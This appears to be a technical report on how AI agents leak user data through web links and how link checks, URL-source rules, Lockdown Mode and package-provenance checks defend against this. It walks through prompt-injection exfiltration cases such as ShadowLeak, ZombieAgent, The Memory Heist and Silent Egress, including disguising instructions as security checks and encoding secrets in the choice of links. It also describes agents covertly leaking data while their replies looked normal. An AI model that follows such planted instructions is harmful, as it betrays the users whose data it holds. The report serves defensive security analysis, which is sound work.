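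Few sites block OAI-SearchBot. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by the web-scraping company Zyte, found valid robots.txt files for 8,419 of 11,100 landing pages. It puts the share of sites disallowing OAI-SearchBot at 2.9%, compared with 8.4% for GPTBot. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that three of 569 startup websites (0.5%) blocked at least one search crawler from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity on 7 October 2026. That share is probably lower than for the web as a whole, because startups usually want strangers to find them.

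Many site owners have expressed no preference about AI crawlers specifically. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13.1% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had explicit rules for them. On the other sites, AI crawlers can follow only the general rules, if there are any.

More popular sites are more likely to block GPTBot, a training crawler. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked it in August and September 2025, compared with 13.4% of the top hundred thousand and 25.2% of the top thousand. Site owners have more reason to block a training crawler than a search crawler. But if blocking of the search crawler also rises with popularity, agents will encounter blocked sites at a higher rate than 2.9%, because they mostly visit the sites that people visit.

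Surveys of robots.txt also miss some blocking, because many sites use a service such as Cloudflare or Akamai to turn away automated visitors. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages it can't crawl to check these services as well as robots.txt.

When a site opts out of OpenAI's search crawler, ChatGPT warns the user and asks them to confirm every link to that site. ChatGPT can still visit the site once the user confirms. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording under which ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt. Under the current documentation, the rules "may not apply" to those visits because a user started them. The warning gives site owners a reason to allow the search crawler, whatever they think of AI search. If they change their minds, OpenAI's search systems take about a day to adjust.

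Three other kinds of page will often be missing, however welcoming their owners are:

- **Pages behind a login.** The crawler has no account, so it can't see a shared document or an order history.
- **Pages that a site creates for one search.** A travel site may produce a new address for every combination of dates, airports and passengers. Common searches may be in the index because somebody has linked to them, but most combinations won't be.
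- **Very new pages.** These matter most to an agent that is following the news.

No one can say what share of the web an index covers, because the number of addresses has no limit. A calendar page with a link to the next month can generate new ones forever. Even knowing the size of the crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, we can tell little about how often it would contain an agent's next link. The useful measure is how often honest requests fail the check. Surveys of robots.txt can't provide this, because a site can allow the crawler and still have most of its addresses missing from the index, as the travel site would.

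### Asking the user

When ChatGPT can't verify a link, the user may see a box titled "Check this link is safe". It shows the address, a notice that the link may share information from the conversation with another party, and options to copy or open the link.

This question is narrower than whether the site is trustworthy, and some users will be able to answer it. Anyone can spot their own email address at the end of a link, but a long string of letters and numbers, which is normal in links to shared documents and online shops, is much harder to judge. In OpenAI's account from March 2026, the software shows the user the information it would send, which is easier to judge than the raw address.

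The number of warnings matters as much as their wording. Suppose an agent opens 50 addresses per task, 4% of them are missing from the index, and the software asks the user before opening each missing one. The user would see two warnings per task. If an attack triggered a warning in one task out of 10,000, there would be about 20,000 false warnings for every real one. These numbers are invented, but attacks are rare enough in ordinary use that nearly all warnings would be false under any plausible numbers, and a user who always clicked "open" would almost always be right.

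OpenAI's design reduces the number by sometimes sending the agent to another website. The user usually loses little by this when several sites have the same facts. It doesn't help when the user wants a particular page, such as a booking or a colleague's document, and these are also the pages the index is most likely to lack.

Chrome's designers use confirmations mainly for actions with serious consequences. The agent has to ask before it visits certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to stop before completing a purchase or sending a message. Users are more likely to judge these questions correctly because they know, for example, whether they wanted to buy something.

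### Where in the conversation the address came from

Anthropic's Claude models have a tool called web_fetch for reading pages. The software checks whether the exact address has already appeared in certain parts of the conversation, without using a web index. To limit leaks, Claude "is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs", according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*.

The newer documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, lists three permitted sources:

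- the user's messages
- the results of tools that run on the developer's side
- the results of earlier web searches and page fetches

An address that appears only in Claude's own writing produces an error. So does one that appears only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The developer has to repeat it in a user message to make it available.

This rule works well in several cases where an index fails. If the user pastes in a link to a page published a minute ago, Claude can read it, as long as the page is public and the site allows it. (Unlike ChatGPT-User, web_fetch won't fetch addresses that robots.txt disallows.) The rule also needs no crawler, and the software doesn't have to check the address with anyone else.

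However, this is only a partial check of prior existence, because the address has to exist before Claude requests it but not before the conversation began. An attacker's server can create a new page during the conversation, and under the original rule Claude could follow any link on that page. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool in the Claude app from following links in the pages it fetches.

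Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface have to make that choice themselves. According to the newer documentation, links from fetched pages are still allowed by default, but developers can use the url_sources setting to accept only links from web searches, or to turn off any of the three sources.

Anthropic shows developers how to use the same setting to exclude the results of a tool that runs code written by Claude. Such code can print an address that Claude composed. By default, that address counts as a tool result, so the fetch tool can retrieve it.

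Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications paste outside text, such as an email or a support ticket, into the user's message before sending it to the model. Any address in that text then counts as one the user typed. Only the developer knows which words came from the user, so the rule depends on how carefully the developer keeps those words separate from the pasted text.

Anthropic has since added a rule about secrets that existed before the conversation. The tool refuses an address that seems to contain a credential, such as a password or an API key (a code that gives a program access to a service), unless the credential is also in the system prompt or the text of a user message. If an agent finds a sign-in link in the user's mailbox, the link has an acceptable origin, but this rule can still stop the agent from opening it because the credential appears only in a tool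 result. The rule depends on software recognising a credential by its appearance, which is less certain than comparing two addresses.

Anthropic advises developers not to rely on these rules alone when Claude handles untrusted text and sensitive data together. They can turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to a list of domains, though such a list brings back the problems with trusted sites.

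The two companies' approaches overlap, because OpenAI checks whether an address already existed but makes an exception for addresses the user typed, which is a rule about origin. A cautious developer could apply both checks in full and let the agent open an address found on a web page only if it was also in an independent index. This would block an attacker's newly written links, but also many links on legitimate new pages.

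### Reading stored copies

OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive information. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The site's owner therefore can't learn anything from the address or from the order in which the agent reads pages. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to individuals in June.

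This protection limits what users can do. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, ChatGPT may not show images from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work. OpenAI also doesn't promise that leaks are impossible, because connected apps and new techniques can still let data out.

| Rule | What the software checks | An honest request that it stops |
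|---|---|---|
| List of trusted sites | Whether the domain is on the list | A page on a small site that nobody has added |
| OpenAI's link check | Whether a crawler has recorded the exact address | A results page made for one search |
| Claude's web_fetch | Whether the exact address was in a permitted part of the conversation | An address that Claude remembers from its training |
| Lockdown Mode | Whether OpenAI has a stored copy | This morning's news |

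### A private index compared with a public log

OpenAI's index lacks most of what makes a transparency log trustworthy. Outsiders can't read its entries, and the software gets a yes or no without an inclusion proof. No witness has signed a checkpoint that would show when OpenAI added an address. If OpenAI added an address today and treated it as old, nobody outside the company could tell.

This matters less than it would for certificates. A certificate log protects people from authorities and log operators they have never dealt with, whereas a ChatGPT user has already given OpenAI the conversation. OpenAI could misuse it without tampering with an index. The check is meant to stop a different attacker, who controls neither the index nor the software that consults it.

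Honest mistakes are a stronger reason for outside scrutiny. The check depends on keeping users' traffic out of the index, and a fault in the crawler's inputs could let some in unnoticed. Positive Security could find the private links on urlscan.io because the service's records were open to search, which also exposed the links to everyone else.

Publishing a web index would let monitors look for addresses that contain personal data and for sites preparing large sets of suspicious addresses. Other companies could also use the index for their own agents. But if the crawler had picked up a private link that someone carelessly posted on a public page, the link would become easier to find and could not be deleted from an append-only log. Publishing only hashes of the addresses would hide them from casual readers and still allow inclusion proofs, but monitors could no longer read the addresses they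 were meant to check.

Existing public crawls offer part of the benefit. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, periodically releases large collections of web pages that anyone can download. An agent's developer who saved a release in March would have a list of addresses that nothing said in April could have influenced, and would not have to trust OpenAI or consult anyone during a conversation. The list would be less complete for recent pages because it would not change until the next release. In Zyte's survey, 7.3% of sites also disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, two and a half times the share that disallowed OpenAI's search crawler.

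## How data has leaked through links that passed the check

An index of old addresses can show that a link contains none of the user's secrets, but not why the agent chose that link over another. Suppose the index includes two old pages from a travel blog, one about Rome and one about Oslo. A malicious instruction tells the agent to open the Rome page if the user has a hospital appointment this month, and the Oslo page otherwise. Either address passes the check, because it is in the index and is the same for every visitor. The blog's owner then learns from the server log whether the user has an appointment.

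The agent opens the address a = f(s), where s is the secret and f is the attacker's rule for choosing an address. The check examines only a. Anyone who knows f and sees a learns something about s, unless f gives the same address for every secret. One address usually reveals little, but an agent can open many links in one task, and researchers have used this to extract names and other personal details.

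### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

OpenAI adopted its index after two rounds of attack and repair in 2025, both started by the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw in Deep Research that affected users who had connected it to Gmail and let it browse. An attacker sent a user one email with hidden instructions that the agent would read. The agent then sent private data from the inbox to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

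Earlier attacks of this type relied on the user's own app to load an image. In ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network couldn't detect it. A check on images in the web app, like the original url_safe, wouldn't have helped either. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and patched the flaw in early August.

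ShadowLeak's links met none of the three conditions for a prior-existence check. The agent added the stolen data to the attacker's address, creating a new address that no record could have contained.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT open links exactly as it received them, without adding anything even when told to. Like an index, this rule is meant to keep secrets out of the address, but it doesn't use a record. It required only that somebody had supplied the link, and that person could be the attacker.

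In the ZombieAgent attack, the malicious email contained a set of ready-made links, and ChatGPT leaked the data through which links it opened and in what order. ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rule throughout. The links also existed before the conversation, since the email was already in the inbox when the user asked for help with it. The missing condition was an independent record, since the only evidence that the links existed was the attacker's email.

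Radware also got around a restriction on Memory, where ChatGPT keeps facts about the user. OpenAI had stopped chats from using Memory after they used connected apps such as Gmail, but a chat could still use Memory first and then the apps. A malicious file that a user shared once could leave a standing instruction in Memory that made ChatGPT leak data in later chats before it answered. In another demonstration, Radware tampered with a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Checking links would not prevent such advice, because no data has to leave the conversation.

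Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports, and three days later sent a version that worked every time. Bugcrowd reproduced it on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would now open a link from an email only if it was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. OpenAI published its general account of the link check six weeks later.

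The index supplied the independent record that the previous rule lacked, but the published steps still omit the time condition. Adding a minimum age would make an attacker who puts up pages in advance wait longer, but it would not stop data from leaking through the choice among links, however old they were.

### The hole in Claude's web_fetch

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a related weakness in Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which accepts only addresses that have appeared in certain parts of the conversation. Paul found it in the ordinary Claude app. Claude keeps a daily summary of the user's recent conversations, sees it at the start of each new one, and can search older ones. Paul wanted to know whether a website could obtain this information.

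The first attempt failed because Cloudflare had put a robots.txt file on Paul's site without asking, and the tool followed it. Once Paul had dealt with the file, Claude could read the site, but Anthropic's rule, as intended, still stopped it from opening an address it had composed from Paul's name.

But the tool accepted any link on a page that Claude had already fetched. Paul's server showed Claude a page of links to choose from and created another after each click, so the sequence of links Claude followed revealed the answer.

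Paul also had to get past Claude's caution. Simple injections worked unreliably, so he disguised the request as a routine security check. The site showed the request only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude (Willison, 2026), which made the attack harder for anyone else to spot. Claude then gave away Paul's details without any sign to the user that something was wrong. The details included a home city, a common answer to the security questions companies use to confirm identity.

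The old web_fetch rule lacked both the independence condition and the time condition, so the attacker could supply the evidence that a link existed, and could do so during the conversation. An index would have stopped Paul's version of the attack, because the pages didn't exist until Claude requested them.

Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by barring Claude from following links in fetched pages. This also limits ordinary browsing, since Claude can no longer go from a site's contents page to a chapter unless the chapter also appears in a search or the user pastes in the link. Claude can still open search results, so its choice of which existing pages to open could still leak data, although an attacker would first have to get suitable pages into the results.

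### What indexed links still allow

Rehberger described the trick of choosing among fixed links in 2023, and on Embrace The Red he judges that it can still be used against the index. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this weakness. The attacker now needs pages that OpenAI's crawler has recorded, but Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website or blog probably has enough of them already. The index therefore hinders attackers less than it might seem to.

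Rehberger expects these leaks to be small, but many damaging secrets are short. Whether someone is pregnant, or whether a company is about to be sold, is a yes-or-no question, as with the hospital appointment above. A long document would be harder to leak, since the agent would have to open a great many links and might fail or attract attention.

Two technical accidents already get in the attacker's way. Browsers keep copies of what they have loaded, so a repeated request may never reach the attacker's server, and requests can arrive out of order. Rehberger suggests turning the former into a deliberate defence, in either of two ways:

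- The software keeps each response for a while, perhaps only a few minutes, and reuses it if the agent asks for the same address again.
- The software refuses to let the agent open the same address twice in one session.

With either measure, the attacker's server sees at most one request for each page during that period, which makes it harder to send a message that needs the same link more than once. The first visit to each page still reaches the server, and Rehberger accepts that some data could get out. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already uses either measure.

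Reusing the earlier response seems better than refusing a repeat request. An agent that needs to reread an article gets the same copy as before, and the user loses nothing. If the request were refused, the agent would have to work from whatever it had kept of the article. Either measure would be a nuisance when the page changes by the minute, such as when an agent is watching for concert tickets.

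### Reading only from storage

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode hides the agent's choices from site owners by reading only stored copies of pages, but this works only if OpenAI collects those copies independently of what users ask for. If a request for a missing page caused the crawler to fetch it later, the visit would appear in the site's log and reveal the agent's choice after a delay. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its network, which seems to rule this out, at least during the chat.

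Stored pages and uploaded files can contain malicious instructions, as live pages can, and OpenAI says these could still affect what ChatGPT writes. Data can still leave mainly through connected apps. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections. In large organisations, an administrator decides which apps to leave on.

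OpenAI advises those administrators against any use of an untrusted app. It also advises against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that no attacker would see the result. An attacker might see, for example, a comment on a document that people outside the company can open. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though the leaked data may come from there.

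Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. Willison (2026) nevertheless wrote that it "looks really good to me" when OpenAI began offering it to individuals. Lockdown Mode is the only defence in this section that deals directly with the choice among web pages, but it requires the user to give up the live web.

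### Trusted domains that leaked

Attackers have also got past lists of trusted domains without choosing links cleverly. In ForcedLeak, the Salesforce case involving an expired domain, the malicious instruction arrived through a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. It stayed there until an employee asked the AI about that enquiry, as Willison explains.

In other cases the domain still belonged to a reputable owner, but the service there stored whatever it received. A user asked Superhuman AI, the email assistant that leaked data to a Google form, to summarise recent mail, and one malicious email led it to send out the contents of dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar problem in November 2025, when its default list included a service that lets anyone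 set up a page and record the requests it receives.

Data can leak even through the AI company's own domain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, allows outgoing traffic only to certain domains by default, including the one for Anthropic's API. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a malicious instruction could give the agent the attacker's own API key and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The domain and the service were both genuine, and a list of allowed domains doesn't restrict which account receives the files.

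Anthropic had received a warning about this route. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a leak through the same interface, which Rehberger reported to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger objected, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." After public discussion, Anthropic accepted on 30 October that the leak was a valid security issue, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. PromptArmor's demonstration followed about eleven weeks later.

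A leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork would have bypassed any check that ran only when the agent itself opened a web page. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and a message could contain an image from an outside site. When the user opened the message, their mail program requested the image. That request could pass on a link for downloading one of the user's files without a password.

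### The Silent Egress experiment

These cases show that leaks are possible, but not how often attacks succeed. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate in a small test system at eBay. Their agent automatically previewed any page the user mentioned, and the user always asked it to summarise the page. The researchers put a secret in the text the agent could see, hid an instruction in the page, and recorded every request that reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

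The experiment varied where the instruction appeared (the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to give the secret in one request or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs, for a total of 480.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. (The paper's abstract gives about 0.89, the rate for the runs with redirects.) In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked normal, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed them. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, which gave it no reason to.

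The 88% counts every request to the attacker's server, including those that didn't contain the secret. When the instruction was to send everything at once, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in about 97% of them. When the instruction was to send the secret in pieces, the agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, but the first request contained any of the secret in only 26%. The paper also gives 16% for the first three requests together. By the paper's own definition, that figure can't be lower than the one for the first request, so the results for split secrets are less reliable than the rest.

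Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Marking outside text as untrusted data | 30 of 30 |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 20 of 30 |
| Both of these | 17 of 30 |
| List of permitted domains | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and domains | 0 of 30 |
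| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for random-looking strings in the address | 0 of 30 |

Warnings to the model helped somewhat, though the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance. Rules that software enforced outside the model stopped everything, but the test was easy for them because the attacker's domain had a name that revealed its purpose and was plainly not on the permitted list. The researchers say that an attacker could instead use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one.

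The results for the two content filters are also hard to interpret. The agent tried to send data in all 30 runs without defences, but in only 7 runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitoring is active. But a filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't change what the model writes, unless the model has information about the filter.

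The experiment did not test a prior-existence check. Exact matching would probably have stopped both forms of the attack, including the one that splits the secret to get past filters that look for whole passwords, because even a request with a quarter of the secret has a new address. The experiment also did not measure how often an agent would leak data by choosing among old links, which is the attack that an index does not stop.

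The larger limitation is the model, since all the runs used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. The reports on Claude and ChatGPT suggest the opposite, at least for blunt attacks. Paul had trouble getting simple injections to work, and OpenAI says its training defeats most of the attacks it knows of.

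A later test suggests that the whole product matters as much as the model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) measured whether outside text could make agents disclose a secret they had been told to protect. Attacks that presented the theft as part of the task worked much better than plain ones. When the researchers removed the order to keep the secret, plain attacks still never worked, and the success rate of the disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be chance. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, but the model that developers use through the API leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say whether the link check, the training or something else caused the difference.

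Lan and colleagues propose a more general defence, which is to track where text came from. The software would mark everything from a web page, along with any request that the page influenced. It could then block the marked request, ask the user about it or record it. In principle this also covers a choice among old links, since the mark depends on the page's influence and not on what the address contains. But it is hard to tell whether the page influenced a request, because a language model reads the page, the secret and the user's request as one text. A cautious system would have to mark nearly every request the agent made after reading a web page, and would soon be asking the user about each one.

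## Checking a package against a registry's signed records

An attacker who uses a link to steal data has to get the agent to send the data, but a malicious package's code runs on the user's computer and can find and send the data itself. Some packages run code as soon as the agent installs them, so the agent's installer, the program that downloads packages, has to check the exact code before any of it runs.

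Two public transparency logs make such checks possible. The Go programming language's checksum database lets an installer confirm that it received the same code as everyone else. Sigstore, which npm and PyPI use, lets an installer confirm which project's build system produced a file.

### Go's checksum database

Go programmers share code as modules, which an installer can fetch directly from wherever the author keeps them, often GitHub. A version number is usually a tag, a label that the author attaches to one state of the code and can later move. Cox and Valsorda (2019) wanted to stop an author, or someone who had broken into the code's host, from later serving different code under the same version number. Go already saved the hashes of a project's dependencies in a file called go.sum, which exposed changes made after the first download. But on the first download, the installer had no hash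 to compare with and accepted whatever code it received.

Go's designers in effect created a single go.sum file for all public modules, kept in a transparency log that Google runs. They define correct code as "the same code everyone else downloads", so they don't have to establish who a module's author is or ask authors to look after signing keys.

Suppose an agent adds a new module to a project. The go command, Go's standard tool, takes these steps:

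1. It looks for the module and version in the project's go.sum file. If they are there, it compares the hashes and doesn't contact the database.
2. If they aren't, it asks the database, which returns the entry, the entry's position in the log and a signed checkpoint.
3. It checks that the entry is in the log, and that the log has only grown since the last checkpoint it saved.
4. It hashes the downloaded code and compares the result with the entry.
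5. If the hashes match, it adds the new one to go.sum. If they differ, or the database can't supply an entry, the installation stops.

An entry links a module's path and version number to the hash of its code. It doesn't show who wrote the code or whether anyone reviewed it. Because authors can compare the entry with their own copy, Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, considers the arrangement about as secure as authors' own signatures and much more practical.

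If a version isn't in the log, the database tries to fetch and record it before answering, so an agent's own query can create the entry it finds. This makes a lookup unreliable as a prior-existence check, because a module that an attacker published during the conversation would pass.

An installer can use a checkpoint saved before the task, like the six o'clock one described earlier, to tell whether a version was in the log when the checkpoint was saved. The log numbers its entries from 0, so if the checkpoint covers 50,000,000 entries and the database returns entry 50,000,012 for a version, the installer should treat that version as new. Cox and Valsorda's design doesn't include this comparison, because its purpose is to give everyone the same code, whether new or old.

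### How Sigstore ties a file to its source

Attackers seldom tamper with a popular project's public source code, where others might notice. According to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), they more often steal credentials and publish a malicious version directly to the registry. A maintainer's signature gives little protection if the thief also has the signing key, and it doesn't show which source code went into the package.

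npm's provenance attestations move the signing from the maintainer to the build service. Many projects have a service such as GitHub Actions build and publish their releases by following a workflow, a file of instructions in the project's repository. A release with provenance goes through these steps:

1. The build service produces the package and a statement about it. The statement contains the package's name, version and hash, the repository, the commit (the exact saved state of the source code) and the workflow file.
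2. The service creates a pair of keys for this release alone.
3. GitHub issues the job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow. The service sends this token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which returns a short-lived certificate tying the key to the workflow.
4. The service signs the statement and deletes the private key.
5. It adds the signed statement to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
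6. It sends the package and the attestation to npm, which checks the signature and the identity in the certificate before accepting them.

Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI already receives a token of this kind when a workflow uploads a package. The token is secret, so PyPI can't publish it as evidence. PyPI could publish the facts in the token without Sigstore, but users would then have to trust it to report them honestly. With Sigstore, they can check the signature themselves.

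A PyPI project's workflow signs each file in a release separately. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* treats an attestation as verified only if it has inclusion proofs from two logs, Rekor and a log of the certificates that Fulcio issues. A project that monitors the certificate log can find out if Fulcio has issued a certificate in its name without a valid token.

| | Go checksum database | npm and PyPI attestations |
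|---|---|---|
| What an entry binds | A module's path and version to the hash of its code | A file's hash to a repository and workflow |
| When it enters the log | When somebody first asks for the version | When the project builds or publishes the release |
| What a mismatch reveals | This copy differs from everyone else's | The file changed after signing, or came from somewhere else |
| What it leaves open | Who wrote the code and what it does | What ran inside the workflow and what the code does |

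### What an installer has to verify

For a package with an attestation, the installer hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the attestation. It checks the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proofs. Then it compares the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones it expects.

Software can do every step before that last comparison without knowing anything about the project. The comparison needs an expected repository, and the installer must get it from a source that the attacker doesn't control. If the installer accepts any repository, an attacker can build a copycat package in their own repository and give it a genuine attestation. ONNX, a machine-learning project, publishes a command for checking its releases that requires the user to name the repository, onnx/onnx.

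An agent can't ask the user about each of several hundred dependencies. It could take the expected publishers from a lock file, the list of exact package versions that a project uses. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives this as a reason for recording publishers in Python's lock-file format: once you know where a file should come from, you can verify that it did. Alternatively, the installer can record each package's publisher the first time it handles the package and raise an alert if the publisher changes. That record doesn't help with a package new to the installer, which is the usual situation when a web page has just told the agent to install something.

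Remembering publishers also works badly if the comparison is too exact. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the method on 165 packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. Comparing the whole identity in the certificate set off an alert for 125 of them (75.8%), mostly because the identity includes the branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for each release. Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro recommends comparing the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and comparing the branch name only for projects that maintain older versions on separate branches.

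PyPI accepts a publish attestation only from the workflow that the project registered, but it accepts a more general provenance attestation from any workflow in the repository, because one workflow may build a file and another may publish it. A cautious installer would have to add its own rule for provenance attestations.

GitHub's command for verifying attestations, `npm audit signatures`, checks packages that are already installed, but an agent's installer should finish checking a package before running its installation scripts.

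### Five registries compared

Santos-Grueiro also measured how much of this evidence exists, using release histories from April 2024 to September 2026 for 1,181 packages in four samples across five registries. Each package had at least four releases in that period, so the results describe actively maintained packages, not whole registries. The table shows, for the first three samples, the percentage of packages with at least one release that had each kind of information.

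| Registry | Publisher | Repository link | Build workflow | Build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 100 | 86 | 42 | 43 |
| PyPI (Python) | 40 | 87 | 37 | 40 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 100, as a registered project name | 91 | none | none |
| crates.io (Rust) | 100 | 94 | none | 13, unsigned |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | none | 63 | none | none |

The repository links are the least useful column, because a package's author can enter any address and npm doesn't verify the link unless the package has provenance. Maven Central requires a signature on every file, but the keys belong to the projects, so checking one means knowing which key to expect. RubyGems and Maven Central also offer Sigstore signatures through separate services. These signatures covered 5.9% of the sampled releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central.

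In the last three samples together, 51.4% of the popular npm packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of those drawn at random. The difference is 25.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.7 to 37.1. Some packages can't have provenance, because GitHub (2023) restricted the feature to public packages with public source repositories when npm made it generally available.

An agent that required provenance would therefore refuse nearly half of even the popular packages. Dependencies make this worse. If each of ten packages independently had a 51.4% chance of having provenance, all ten would have it about one time in 800. Real packages aren't independent, since one project often publishes many of them, but a strict rule would still block most installations with more than a few packages.

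### A rule against weaker evidence

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that compares each package only with its own past. pnpm introduced it in November 2025, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use it.

The rule gives each version of a package a rank. In pnpm 10, a version has rank 2 if it came from a trusted publisher, a workflow that the project has registered with npm to publish without a maintainer's password. It has rank 1 if it has only provenance, and rank 0 if it has neither. pnpm refuses a version if any earlier one has a higher rank, though for a stable version it ignores earlier test releases. A thief who publishes from their own computer with a stolen password would normally produce a version of rank 0, which pnpm would refuse if the project's earlier releases had rank 1 or 2.

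To measure how often the rule blocks installs, Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and a sample of 997 others that had recently been updated. With pnpm 10.29.3, the rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases the package itself was acceptable but one of its dependencies wasn't. Because 34 releases caused all 92 failures, the rates depend heavily on a few packages, and the 95% intervals are wide (0.0% to 4.5% for the popular group and 4.1% to 11.7% for the other). In a second sample of recently updated packages, drawn a week later, the rule blocked 9.2%.

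Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone published malicious versions with stolen credentials. Registries had removed these versions, so the test used records that Santos-Grueiro rebuilt from advisories and postmortems. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. These came from 5 attacks, the only ones whose packages had earlier releases with provenance or a similar attestation. Of the 24 releases it missed, 13 were older than npm provenance, so no such rule could have caught them.

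This estimate is still generous, because the attackers weren't trying to get past the rule. pnpm checks that evidence is present, but not that it names the right repository. Santos-Grueiro judges that attackers with the same access could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence.

Santos-Grueiro then examined every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. Attackers had compromised 1,654 established packages, of which 289 (17.5%) had an earlier release with evidence to compare against. The rule could not help with the rest. A single self-spreading attack can hit hundreds of packages and shift this percentage a great deal. When Santos-Grueiro allowed for this, the 95% interval ran from 6.5% to 43.9%. As more projects adopt provenance, the rule should be able to detect a larger share of attacks, but it should also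 block more honest releases.

### The false alarm over semver 6.3.1

One harmless release of semver caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Semver is a small package for comparing version numbers, and developers and their tools download it about a billion times a week.

In June 2023 semver's maintainers fixed a flaw that could make a program hang on certain text. They published the fix as version 7.5.2, with provenance. Many projects still used version 6, so in July a maintainer applied the fix to the older code and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm orders versions by publication date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.5.2. Version 6.3.1 ranks 0 because it lacks provenance, while 7.5.2 ranks 1, so pnpm refuses the security fix as a "possible package takeover".

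The alarm persists because nobody has published another release of version 6 since then. Every package that depends on 6.3.1 fails with it, including the current version 7 of Babel, a widely used JavaScript compiler. Recent versions of pnpm choose the newest acceptable version within the range a project allows. This can be worse than an error, because a project that allows any version 6 would get an older semver that still has the flaw.

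A pnpm user proposed comparing 6.3.1 only with other releases of version 6. One of pnpm's maintainers replied that someone with a stolen token can publish under any version number. The attack on axios, a popular package for making web requests, supports the maintainer's point. In March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions, one numbered 0.30.4. The real maintainers had published 0.30.3 without provenance from the same account, so a comparison within the 0.30 series found nothing unusual. In the study's replay, comparing within each series would have cleared up to 59 of the 92 failed installations but flagged only 14 of the 41 malicious releases.

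pnpm can also skip the check for releases older than a chosen age. This removed all 16 failures among popular packages in the study, because every release that caused them was more than 600 days old. But an old malicious release would escape the check in the same way.

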